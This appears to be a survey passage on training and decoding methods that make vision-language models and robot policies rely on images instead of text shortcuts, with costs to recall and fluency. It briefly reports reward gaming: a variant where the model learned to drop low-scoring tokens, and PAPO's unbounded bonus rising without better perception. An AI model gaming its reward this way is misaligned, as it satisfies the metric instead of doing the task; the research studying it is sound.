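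## Training models to depend on the image

The methods described so far correct a trained model each time it answers. Changing the training could instead stop the model from learning the shortcut. Sentence-level preference training and *See or Guess* take this approach for captions. Most newer work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

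### Why rewarding correct answers permits guessing

A common method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to the same question. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives it a reward, and training then uses each response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers "What colour is the bus?" four times for a photo of a yellow school bus, twice with "yellow" and twice with "orange". The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. One "yellow" may have come from the photo and the other from the language prior, but training strengthens both equally. As *ASTERISM* (2026) points out, GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage. So when a question comes with several images, the update doesn't distinguish an answer based on one image from an answer that combines several.

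*Evidence-RL* (2026) states the problem formally. Let G be 1 for a grounded answer and 0 for a guess, and let S be a reward computed from the text of the question and answer alone. Then:

I(S; G | question, answer) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Two identical answers to the same question get the same reward regardless of how the model reached them, and using a more capable judge doesn't change this if the judge reads only text.

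The answers in an answer key depend on the images. If half the school buses in the training photos were blue, a model that always guessed "yellow" would lose half its reward on questions about their color. When a model is rewarded for correct answers, guessing from the text therefore works only as well as the text predicts those answers.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems, once with the real figures and once with a plain grey image in place of every figure. Tested with real figures, the first model gained 23.8 percentage points and the second gained 12.5. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images gave 78% of the gain from training with real figures. The models still needed the figures at test time, since almost all of the improvement vanished without them. But much of what they had learned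 can't have come from looking at figures.

Next, they built a task that the model could not solve from text alone. Each question came with two versions of a plot, which usually had different answers. For example, one question asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which was −1 in one plot and 6 in the other. Training with the same kind of reward raised the 7B model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any it had trained on. Training with grey images produced essentially no gain. In a shorter run, accuracy rose by 32.3 points with the plots alone, but by only 12.0 when the prompt also included a caption from which the model could work out the answer without the image.

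So far, this evidence covers only computer-drawn plots. It is harder to find everyday photos with questions that reveal nothing about the answer, which is one reason to change the reward instead.

### Rewarding dependence on the right region

*Evidence-RL* adds a test of the image to the reward. For each response, the method does the following:

1. It takes the box around a relevant object from MSCOCO's labels as the evidence region, and picks three other regions of the same size.
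2. It hides one region at a time by replacing its image tokens with the average of neighbouring tokens, and measures how far the response's log-probability drops.
3. It compares the drops:

margin = tanh[ (drop for evidence region − average drop for other regions) / standard deviation of the other drops ]

4. It uses the margin to scale the reward for a correct answer:

gate = ½ × [1 + tanh(margin / 0.2)]

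reward = correctness × gate + 0.1 × margin

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A correct answer with a margin of 0 keeps half its reward, and a wrong answer can gain at most 0.1.

Suppose hiding three patches of street lowers the log-probability of a response ending in "yellow" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If hiding the bus lowers it by 1.2, the margin and the gate are both about 1. If the drop is only 0.1, the margin is −0.84 and the gate is almost 0, so the correct guess gets almost no reward. The gate is steep and its scale depends on the spread of just three drops, so small accidental differences can determine the reward.

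In an example from the paper, two responses correctly say that a car has four wheels. In one, the model assumes two at the front and two at the back, and the response receives 0.11. In the other, the model finds one at the front, two at the rear and a spare, and the response receives 0.78. The method can distinguish the responses because their reasoning differs. If two responses had identical wording, their margins could differ only through the random choice of comparison regions.

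The signal is fairly weak. Hiding the evidence region had a larger effect than hiding other regions in 63% of counting examples and 55% of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, where chance is 50%. In 79% of groups for the yes/no questions, every response got the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The method is therefore of little use for questions like those in POPE.

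Training ran for 2,000 steps on 15,314 questions about counts, attributes and positions, with 32 responses per group. It changed only the last four layers and does not slow the finished model.

### Contradictory and missing evidence

The most relevant results come from FREAK, a benchmark whose pictures contradict expectations. They include a rolling pin with one handle and a rickshaw with three tyres, and models often answer "two" for both. These are the scores before and after training with *Evidence-RL*:

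| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0 | 23.1 |

The gains are large for three of the models, but the region test explains only part of the improvement. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the same data with a reward for correctness alone, reached 18.7, achieving about two thirds of the full gain. SophiaVL-R1, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with a reward for good written reasoning, scored 24.2 without any test of the image. Its training data were different, but its score suggests that rewards that don't examine the image can also correct these errors.

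A variant that applied the region test to the whole chain of reasoning scored higher on FREAK (30.4). But it rewarded the average margin per token, so the model learned to drop tokens with low margins, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. The paper's preferred version scores only the final answer and gained slightly more on average across nine benchmarks.

The trained model also behaves differently from the original when the image is blank. Some questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, come with a blank image. For one about the mass of a cement truck, the choices are 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, while the trained one replied that it couldn't tell from the image.

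This seems to be a mistake, although the paper presents it as the intended behaviour. The answer wouldn't change if the picture did, so relying on general knowledge is legitimate. The reward doesn't distinguish this question from one about the colour of a particular bus, so it discourages using knowledge in both. The damage seems limited to prompts with pictures, because the average score on eight text-only tests fell by only 0.27 points.

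### Masking the whole image

PAPO, an earlier method, rewards a model for depending on the image as a whole. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO. They attributed 67% of the errors to misreading the image, such as matching a label to the wrong side of a triangle.

PAPO masks a large part of each training image, for example 60% of its patches, and computes a ratio for each response:

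r = P(response | full image) / P(response | masked image)

It then adds a bonus proportional to r − log r − 1 to the GRPO objective. This expression is 0 when the mask doesn't change the response's probability, 0.31 when the full image doubles it, and 0.19 when the full image halves it. The bonus therefore rewards sensitivity to the mask in either direction, although the ordinary reward still favours correct answers.

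The bonus has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it without getting better at interpreting images, until training collapses. Wang and colleagues noticed that before a collapse, the model's predictions became more random with both the full and the masked image. They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty on that randomness.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.7% accuracy when trained with PAPO, compared with 58.8% with GRPO. On tasks whose questions reveal little about the image, accuracy was 59.4% with PAPO and 54.1% with GRPO, but three quarters of that gain came from a single counting test. Wang and colleagues repeated their error analysis and found that misreadings of the image had fallen by 30.5%.

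In *Evidence-RL*, a 7-billion-parameter PAPO model scored 12.8 on FREAK, barely above the 12.2 of the model without this training. The gain may be small because PAPO's measure of dependence on the image can miss text shortcuts. For example, a model asked to count a rolling pin's handles could recognise the pin and then assume it has two. Masking the image would prevent the recognition, so by PAPO's measure the answer would depend on the image, even though the number came from the language prior.

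In principle, *Evidence-RL* has the same weakness. Hiding everything in the box around an ordinary rolling pin would also make the answer "two" less likely, even if the model never looked at the handles. A stricter test would hide only the handles, but MSCOCO's labels don't mark them.

The paper also reports that PAPO failed when retrained on Qwen3.5-9B. The model got stuck repeating itself, and 58% of its responses hit the 24,000-token limit. The paper proposes a competing method, so its test settings may not have suited PAPO.

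### Separating objects that occur together

In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the reward. They averaged LLaVA's internal vectors for each type of object and compared "dining table" with the ten objects that most often appear with it. The vectors were well separated after the image encoder but close together after the connecting network and in the first 15 of the language model's 40 layers. They had spread out by layer 30 but were close again in the last layer. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on skewed data had mixed up the objects' vectors, so that a table makes the model more likely to mention a chair.

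Their remedy comes from a causal formula called backdoor adjustment. Let z stand for the surroundings, such as whether there are chairs:

ordinary: P(word | table) = sum over z of P(word | table, z) × P(z | table)

adjusted: P(word | do(table)) = sum over z of P(word | table, z) × P(z)

Suppose captions of photos with tables mention a cup 50% of the time when there are chairs and 10% of the time when there are none. If 90% of photos with tables also have chairs, the ordinary probability of "cup" given a table is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. If only 30% of all photos have chairs, the adjusted probability is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. The adjustment removes the part of the association between tables and cups that exists only because tables and chairs appear together.

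A network can't compute this sum over every possible setting, so Causal-LLaVA approximates it. It stores an average vector for each type of object, uses attention to blend these vectors, and adds the blend to the output of the connecting network. A similar module in the last layer uses averages from both images and text.

This approximation undermines the method's justification. The attention weights depend on the current image, so chairs can get more weight when the photo shows a table. The resulting weighting resembles P(z | table), which the adjustment is supposed to replace with P(z).

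The improvements are small. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 52.1% to 51.4%, and the score on POPE's adversarial split rose from 84.2 to 84.6. Hu and colleagues highlight a 22.6% rise on the perception part of MME, but that was for one older model; the other two improved by 6.0% and 0.9%. Plots of the retrained model show the table's vector farther from those of the objects that usually appear with it, but separating the vectors evidently doesn't do much to stop the hallucinations.

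### Visual steps that models skip

Another approach gives the model a visual step to complete before it answers. In latent visual reasoning, the model produces a few vectors, called latent tokens, instead of words partway through its reasoning. During training, the model learns to make these vectors match the encoding of a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the photo.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested whether four such models use their latent tokens. They replaced the tokens with zeros, random noise or the encoding of an unrelated crop, or skipped them. On two visual benchmarks, at least one replacement kept each model's accuracy within two percentage points of normal. The accuracy of LVR, one of the four models, rose from 68% to 76% on BLINK when its latent tokens were all zeros. Some replacements caused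 large drops, probably because the model had never encountered such vectors. But if a model needed the information in its latent tokens, every replacement should have lowered its accuracy.

The correct latent tokens, computed from the real helper images, barely helped either. Viveiros and colleagues suspected the training data, since a crop contains nothing that the model can't already find in the photo. They retrained one of the models, LanteRn, on three kinds of data:

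| Helper image | Correct latent tokens | Tokens from an unrelated image | Zeros | Trained with empty placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the photo | 79% | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Crop of a part hidden in the photo | 75% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Shape after a rotation | 86% | 30% | 25% | 34% |

The model relied on the latent tokens only when they contained information it couldn't easily get elsewhere. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern when a caption made the plots unnecessary.

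A second problem appeared in the rotation task, where the model had to choose among four shapes. When it produced its own latent tokens, accuracy was 33%, close to the 25% expected by chance. These tokens were nearly the same for every question, so they couldn't describe a particular rotation.

### Closing the bypass

*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) introduces CVRR, a design built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that prevents the model from skipping the visual step. CVRR takes the hidden states of the question tokens after layer 21, when they already contain much of the image's content, and passes them through one layer three more times. Each pass can read the image tokens again. CVRR then deletes the image tokens and everything stored from them. The upper layers get the final question states, and the lower layers get only the question's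 text, so the final states are the only source of visual information for the answer.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, a test of small details in large photos, compared with 79.6% for the original model. Six earlier latent-reasoning models, retrained without a bypass, scored between 36% and 40%, about the same as a version of CVRR with no visual input. Closing the bypass therefore works only if the required path starts from states that already contain visual information.

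When Park and colleagues replaced the final states with states from an example that had a different answer, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 14.0%. Replacing them with states from a blank image lowered it to 36.1%.

This shows that the model needs the final states, which the design guarantees, but not that its answers are grounded in the image. If the states contained only the guess "yellow", based on the words "school bus", replacing them would be just as harmful. The replacement also brings in a different question, which could cause errors by itself.

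One of the controls keeps the question the same and takes the states from a different image. On pairs of similar photos from MMVP, this lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. The drop adds no evidence beyond the original accuracy, because the second figure follows from the first. After the swap, the model has the same inputs it would have for the other photo, so it gives that photo's answer. With two possible answers, accuracy must be 100% − 73.3% = 26.7%. The more informative result is that CVRR answered both questions correctly in 52.7% of MMVP's pairs, which a model that ignored the photos could not do.

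The crossed-state test is better because its result doesn't follow from the design. It starts the repeated passes with question states from one photo and image tokens from a similar photo with a different answer. If the passes use the image, correct image tokens should raise accuracy when the starting states are wrong, and wrong image tokens should lower it when the starting states are correct. To exclude other causes, the experimenters repeated the test while blocking the question tokens from accessing the image tokens. Compared with the blocked version, correct image tokens raised accuracy by 14.8 points and wrong ones lowered it by the same amount.

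This shows that the image changes the answer during the repeated passes. Retraining without access to the image in those passes supports this too, as it lowered accuracy by 12 points on V* and by 34.7 points on MMVP's pairs. However, CVRR controls only how visual information reaches the answer. The question's text can still reach it separately, and the final states can contain a language prior as well as the image's content. None of these tests used images that contradict expectations, so they don't show whether the answer would follow the image or the prior.

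### The reverse shortcut in robots

Robot policies built on vision-language models take a camera image and an instruction, and output movements. They often act on the image and ignore the instruction. This is the reverse of the text shortcut, but it arises in the same way. If a cabinet appears in the training data only with "open the cabinet", the policy can predict the right movements from the image alone.

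*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy without any instructions. The policy had a 44.6% success rate on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. On tasks where the same scene could go with several instructions, its success rate was 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the policy with instructions.

Their training method rewards actions that reveal the instruction:

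score = log P(instruction | scene, action) − log P(instruction | scene)

Suppose a bowl could go in a drawer or on a stove, so the scene gives each instruction a probability of 50%. If reaching for the drawer raises the probability of "put the bowl in the drawer" to 95%, the score is log(0.95 / 0.5), or about 0.64. When the scene allows only one task, the score is 0, because the action adds no information about the instruction. On a simulated benchmark that looked different from the training scenes, the method raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change to the architecture alone accounted for 2.3 of those 11.3 points. With real blocks of a colour absent from training, success rose from 2 to 9 out of 30 attempts.

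In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) weaken the visual cue instead. They trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. After the swap, the policy π0 attempted the task it had learned from that angle 99% of the time and never completed the instructed one. Their method, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to predict the task from the image tokens and trains the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail. With scrubbing, π0 no longer followed the angle and completed the instructed task 48% of the time. The method is less reliable for π0.5, a newer policy, which kept the shortcut in one of three training runs.

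A new classifier could still identify the task from the image tokens after training, so scrubbing hadn't removed the cue. Gerigk and colleagues think the visual signal kept changing during training, which made the instruction easier to learn from. Simply penalising attention to the image worked less well, and π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of the swapped trials.

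## What the interventions cost in accuracy and fluency

A multimodal model needs the same text that can mislead it about an image. The question "What colour is the bus?" specifies what to report and what kind of answer to give. The words the model has already written determine which ones can come next grammatically. Knowledge learned from text helps when the photo is unclear, and the question tokens may already hold visual information. An intervention that weakens all of these influences can lead the model to write broken sentences, get answers wrong that it would otherwise get right, or leave things out.

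### Fading image influence and broken sentences

In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) measured how much the image influences each word of a caption. At every step they compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. As LLaVA's captions grew, the distance shrank and hallucinated objects became more common. After about 30 tokens, LLaVA's most likely token was on average close to its most likely token without the image.

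This fading is often harmless. After "Peanut bu", the model doesn't need the photo to finish the word "butter".

Their method, M3ID, is a form of contrastive decoding that gets stronger as the answer gets longer:

new score = log P(with image) + w × [log P(with image) − log P(without image)]

w = e^(λt) − 1

Here t is the number of tokens written so far. With λ at 0.02, the weight w is 0 at the start, 0.2 after 10 tokens, 1.7 after 50 and 6.4 after 100. The correction applies only when no token has a probability above a threshold (30% in the best version). This protects words that are obvious from the grammar.

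Increasing λ shows what too much correction does:

| LLaVA-7B, short captions | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 17.8% | 8.0% | 53.5% |
| M3ID, λ = 0.02 | 13.6% | 5.8% | 55.0% |
| M3ID, λ = 0.03 | 14.7% | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| M3ID, λ = 0.1 | 16.3% | 7.2% | 45.5% |

At the highest setting, most of the reduction in hallucination disappears and the captions leave out more real objects. Favero and colleagues call this overcompensation. In one example, the photo shows a man with a dog on a leash, but the overcorrected caption omits the man. The words about the leashed dog already make a person likely, so the method penalises the correct word for being predictable. Even at the normal setting, detailed captions from the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned 67.4% of the real objects, down from 71.1%.

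Fluency suffers most when the threshold is 100%, which applies the correction to every word. A caption of a hot dog then describes "two footlong foot hotdogs" and loses its syntax. With a stronger correction, the captions fill with Cyrillic letters and stray foreign words such as "Kontrola" and "genomsnitt".

An example shows how the formula can cause this. Suppose the model has written 100 tokens and the next word should be "the", which has a probability of 60% with or without the image, so its score stays at log 0.6, or about −0.5. A stray token has a probability of 0.01% with the image and 0.001% without it. Its score starts at −9.2 but gains 6.4 × log 10, or about 14.7, and ends at 5.5, so the model writes the stray token. The 30% threshold would have prevented this, as would VCD's plausibility constraint, which M3ID doesn't have.

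Favero and colleagues say that M3ID preserves fluency at its normal settings, but their evidence is sample captions without any fluency score.

### Where an edit can still change the answer

An edit inside the network can fail because it is made at too late a layer. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* by removing the visual contribution to the hidden states at one layer at a time. They rescaled each edit to the same size, so that only the layer varied, and measured how much the final probabilities changed.

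In all six models, the effect peaked in the earlier layers and then dropped to a persistently low level. They call the start of this low stretch the Evidence Anchoring Boundary. It is the first layer after the peak at which two numbers are both below 10% of the peak: the average effect over three layers, and the 75th percentile of the effects in the remaining layers. They set the boundary for each model with 48 questions, then compared the effects on either side of it with 72 new ones:

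| Model | Boundary | Effect before ÷ effect after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layer 12 of 32 | 13.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Layer 13 of 40 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Layer 33 of 60 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Layer 16 of 28 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Layer 40 of 64 | 18.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Layer 18 of 36 | 25.0 |

The ratios are large partly because the boundary is defined as the place where the effect becomes small. The boundary also holds for new questions that weren't used to find it. However, a gradual decline would fit the definition as well as a sudden drop, and Zhou and colleagues report only one cutoff and one main type of edit. Other edits could sometimes change an answer in later layers, so the boundary doesn't mark where the image stops mattering.

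They also predicted the model's final answer from intermediate hidden states, and these predictions could keep improving after the boundary. A layer where the answer is easy to predict can therefore be a poor place to edit, which agrees with the steering results of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. An edit there would presumably have to be much stronger and would be more likely to damage something else.

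### The yellow bus in both directions

An edit that changes the answer may make it worse. To find out when this happens, Zhou and colleagues scored competing claims about the same image, such as "the bus is yellow" and "the bus is red". A claim's score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They computed each score twice, first normally and then with the image tokens replaced by an average, which removes most of the visual detail, and subtracted the second score from the first.

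For two claims, the result depends on which one the model prefers without the visual detail. The table gives the score for "yellow" minus the score for "red", so a positive number means the model chooses yellow. The first row uses the paper's own illustration, and the other two are invented:

| What the subtraction removes | Normal image | Averaged image | After subtraction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
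| A preference for red | −0.10 | −0.25 | +0.15 | red → yellow |
| No preference | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 | yellow → yellow |
| A preference for yellow | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.15 | yellow → red |

In the last row, the real photo supports yellow less than the averaged image does, perhaps because the bus stands in red evening light. The language prior outweighed this misleading visual evidence and kept the answer correct until the subtraction removed the prior. The usual contrastive formula with α = 1 is milder because it adds the difference to the original score. It gives +0.05 in the first row and −0.05 in the last, so both answers still flip.

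Zhou and colleagues measured the balance of good and bad changes on pairs of claims from AMBER. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, where the removed preference was wrong | +13.44 | +7.68 | +17.81 |
| All attributes | −0.42 | −4.92 | −0.33 |
| Objects in direct contact | −5.32 | −15.96 | not tested |
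| All attributes, selective subtraction | +1.56 | +1.81 | +1.67 |

The gains in the first row were expected, because the researchers used the correct answers to select pairs with a misleading preference. The second row gives the results without that selection. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtraction gained about 70 correct answers on the 521 misleading pairs and lost about 80 on the other 1,857. Of the three losses on all attributes, only the 4.92 points for the 13-billion-parameter model are clearly distinguishable from zero. The larger loss on the contact questions is also clear, although there are only 94 pairs.

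On POPE's adversarial questions, subtraction did almost nothing to help tell right "yes" answers from wrong ones beyond what the model's original confidence already provided. The AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.53, close to what Bendre and colleagues found for VCD.

### Subtracting only when it helps

The last row of the table comes from a method called calibrated selective routing, which keeps the original answer unless there is evidence for changing it. The method first identifies the type of question. For attributes, it then checks how far apart the competing claims' scores are with the averaged image, how often subtraction changes their order, and whether the preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded. If the preference is weak or unstable, the original score stands. Otherwise the method can blend the two:

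final score = (1 − β) × original score + β × subtracted score

Zhou and colleagues chose the rule using four fifths of the images and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every image. The three gains are small but clearly above zero. The method uses the calibration images to estimate when subtraction tends to help, so it needs recalibrating for new models and tasks. It can't determine whether a particular preference is wrong.

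The same study found that a correction tuned on one benchmark can lower scores on others. The correction, for yes/no questions about objects, adjusts the final logits by their difference from those of an earlier layer. Tuned for POPE's adversarial split, it raised accuracy there by 3.3 to 7.1 points. The same settings changed scores by −4.1 to +0.5 points on TextVQA and by −9.9 to +2.5 on the broader MME benchmark.

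### Acting only when the model neglects the image

*V-ITI* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "over-intervention" for the harm that interventions do to correct answers. In one example, contrastive decoding changes a correct "yellow" to "white". In another, a model that correctly counted one object answers "two" after an intervention increases its attention to the image. The paper's method therefore first tries to detect whether the model is neglecting the image, before it intervenes.

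The detector was built by running the model on clean and disturbed images and training a linear classifier for each attention head to tell from the head's output whether the image was disturbed. Some disturbed images had heavy noise. In others, smoothed vectors replaced the image tokens that normally get the most attention. The best classifiers were in the middle layers and reached 87.6% accuracy.

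During use, V-ITI monitors only the heads with the most accurate classifiers, and the best results came from using the top 10%. If a head's classifier gives a probability of neglect p above 0.5, the method changes the head's output:

new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × image-only output

The image-only output is what the head would produce if all its attention went to image tokens. The strength α is p multiplied by a constant, which worked best between 0.20 and 0.25. If the constant is 0.2 and p is 0.8, α is 0.16. For a head that gives 20% of its attention to the image, the text contribution shrinks by 16% and the image contribution grows by 64%. When p is 0.4, neither contribution changes.

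The most useful result is the effect on general ability, measured here on MM-Vet and on VizWiz, a set of photos and questions from blind people:

| | VizWiz, LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 | VizWiz, Qwen-VL | MM-Vet, Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50.0 | 31.1 | 66.1 | 49.0 |
| VCD | 44.9 | 30.2 | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| ICD | 37.6 | 25.9 | 29.4 | 31.7 |
| V-ITI | 51.7 | 31.7 | 66.9 | 49.8 |

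VCD and ICD cut Qwen-VL's VizWiz accuracy roughly in half, while V-ITI improved it slightly. V-ITI also lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 50.0% to 46.1% and raised its recall from 77.1% to 80.4%. It ran about as fast as greedy decoding, whereas VCD and ICD took about 2.2 times as long.

The detector contributes less than the idea of over-intervention suggests, because the edit is mild enough to do little harm even when it is always on. When Sun and colleagues removed the detector and changed every attention head in the selected layers at every step, VizWiz accuracy was 49.8%, almost the same as for the unmodified model, and POPE accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 87.0% for the full method.

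The POPE results are doubtful. The unmodified model scored 83.5% on the random split, well below the 87.1% that Yin and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, and two of V-ITI's F1 scores on MSCOCO images are too low to be possible with the stated accuracies. The classifiers also learned to recognise disturbed images. A model that follows the words "red bus" in a prompt and ignores a clear image of a yellow one may not produce the same pattern, and Sun and colleagues didn't test such prompts.

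### Captions that name fewer objects

CHAIR doesn't penalise omissions, so recall has to be reported with it. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six methods on three models, in which lower hallucination usually came with lower recall. For LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between CHAIR-S and recall was 0.73. Two methods, both developed by members of this team, reduced hallucination without losing recall. One of them was context embedding injection. VCD and M3ID tended to make descriptions fuller, which raised both recall and hallucination. M3ID had reduced hallucination in its original tests, though on a different model.

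This trade-off is easiest to see in shorter captions. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) trained 32 selected heads and penalized object words when those heads attended too little to the image. CHAIR-S fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, but the average caption shrank from 61 to 30 words and recall dropped from 78% to 70%. The preferred answers in training were short human captions, which probably taught the model to be brief.

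With all captions limited to 64 tokens, the method still had a lower CHAIR-S than the original model, at 21.5% against 28.0%. But its captions averaged 28 words and the original model's averaged 50, so the difference in length could still explain the lower score. Training randomly chosen heads in the same layers brought no improvement, so the choice of heads mattered, but this may be because those heads affect caption length.

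Stronger settings often lower hallucination scores but make captions less complete. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models through Aligning Attention Distribution* (2025), doubling the strength lowered CHAIR-S from 32.8% to 29.4% and recall from 68.0% to 64.4%. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the steering method VTI reached a CHAIR-S of 36.0% with captions 18% shorter than normal and no improvement in CHAIR-I. Li, Ye and colleagues had found no such shortening at a similar CHAIR-S.

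Measuring only caption length can miss a drop in the number of different objects a model names. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, studied versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other teams had trained on preferred and rejected answers. One of them, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the original model but named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Repeating a correct object lowers CHAIR-I by increasing the number of mentions, even though it adds no information.

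Lee then tested how much of each improvement the original model could match just by stopping earlier. Adding a constant to the logit of the end-of-text token makes the model stop sooner. Lee raised the constant until the original model's recall matched that of the trained version:

| | CHAIR-I | Recall | Words per caption | Share of the CHAIR-I gain matched by early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
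| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 86% |

RLAIF-V lowers CHAIR-I by 11.0 points in total. At the same recall, the original model's CHAIR-I is about 7.7%, so 4.3 points of the gain remain, and early stopping accounts for the other 6.7 points, or 61%. On a second set of images, early stopping accounted for 58%, 61% and 74% of the three models' gains. Matching the number of words instead of recall would have made the training look far more successful, because it reproduced no more than 22% of the gain for any of these models.

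Stopping too soon explains little of the trained models' lost recall. When Lee made them write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of it, because at least 94% of the added object mentions were repeats. The training seems to have made them avoid certain objects altogether. Lee didn't test SENTINEL, which Peng and colleagues trained in a similar way, so it is unclear how much of its large drop in hallucination would remain at equal recall.

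Researchers can guard against this by comparing methods only at settings that preserve recall. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) excludes any setting with less than 95% of the original model's recall and still reports an average 33% reduction in CHAIR-S. Causal Route Gating also preserved recall but more than doubled the time per token.

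### Losses outside hallucination tests

Recall covers only the objects on a benchmark's list. Fazli and colleagues looked for wider damage using MMStar, a set of questions chosen because models can't answer them from text alone. No method improved the average score on all three models. In fine-grained perception, only two of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one percentage point, and most lost accuracy. AGLA, a method that adjusts attention, raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 6.4 points in maths but lowered it by 10.4 in science and technology.

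Interventions can lower accuracy on questions that require stored knowledge. On the science questions of MMMU, a university-level benchmark, the contrastive method in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* scored 23%, compared with 32% for ordinary sampling. The method penalises words that don't depend on the image, which may include words that state scientific facts. It also takes about twice as long to run as comparable methods.

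### Measuring fluency

Few papers on these interventions measure fluency, and even fewer use human ratings. One automatic measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* includes a perplexity check but treats it as a rough proxy that needs human evaluation.

Perplexity is particularly awkward for work on text shortcuts. "A blue banana" is harder to predict than "a yellow banana", so a caption that correctly reports the unusual colour scores worse than one that follows the language prior. An alternative is to test how well the edited model predicts ordinary human writing. Huang cites a text-only example in which editing attention heads raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but also raised the model's average loss on web text from 2.16 to 2.41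 (a perplexity increase from about 8.7 to 11.1).

In *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), stronger steering lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination score (CHAIR-S) from 57.6% to 35.4% but raised its repetition score from 1.7 to 5.3. Steering equally hard in the opposite direction made the output degenerate.

Other papers use a language model as the judge. Peng and colleagues prompt theirs to rate grammar, fluency, detail and choice of words from 0 to 10. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) tests a method that adds the logits for the first word of an answer to those for later words, which could put a capitalised "The" in the middle of a sentence. Sentence length didn't change significantly, and a GPT-4-based judge gave captions generated with the method higher quality scores.

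*Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) reported that, by both human ratings and automatic measures, earlier methods often made captions more accurate but less complete. These results are little evidence of whether the sentences read well. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, their method removed an invented oven from the caption of a kitchen photo but left the caption shorter and less fluent. They name human ratings of captions of equal length as the most important test still missing from their work.
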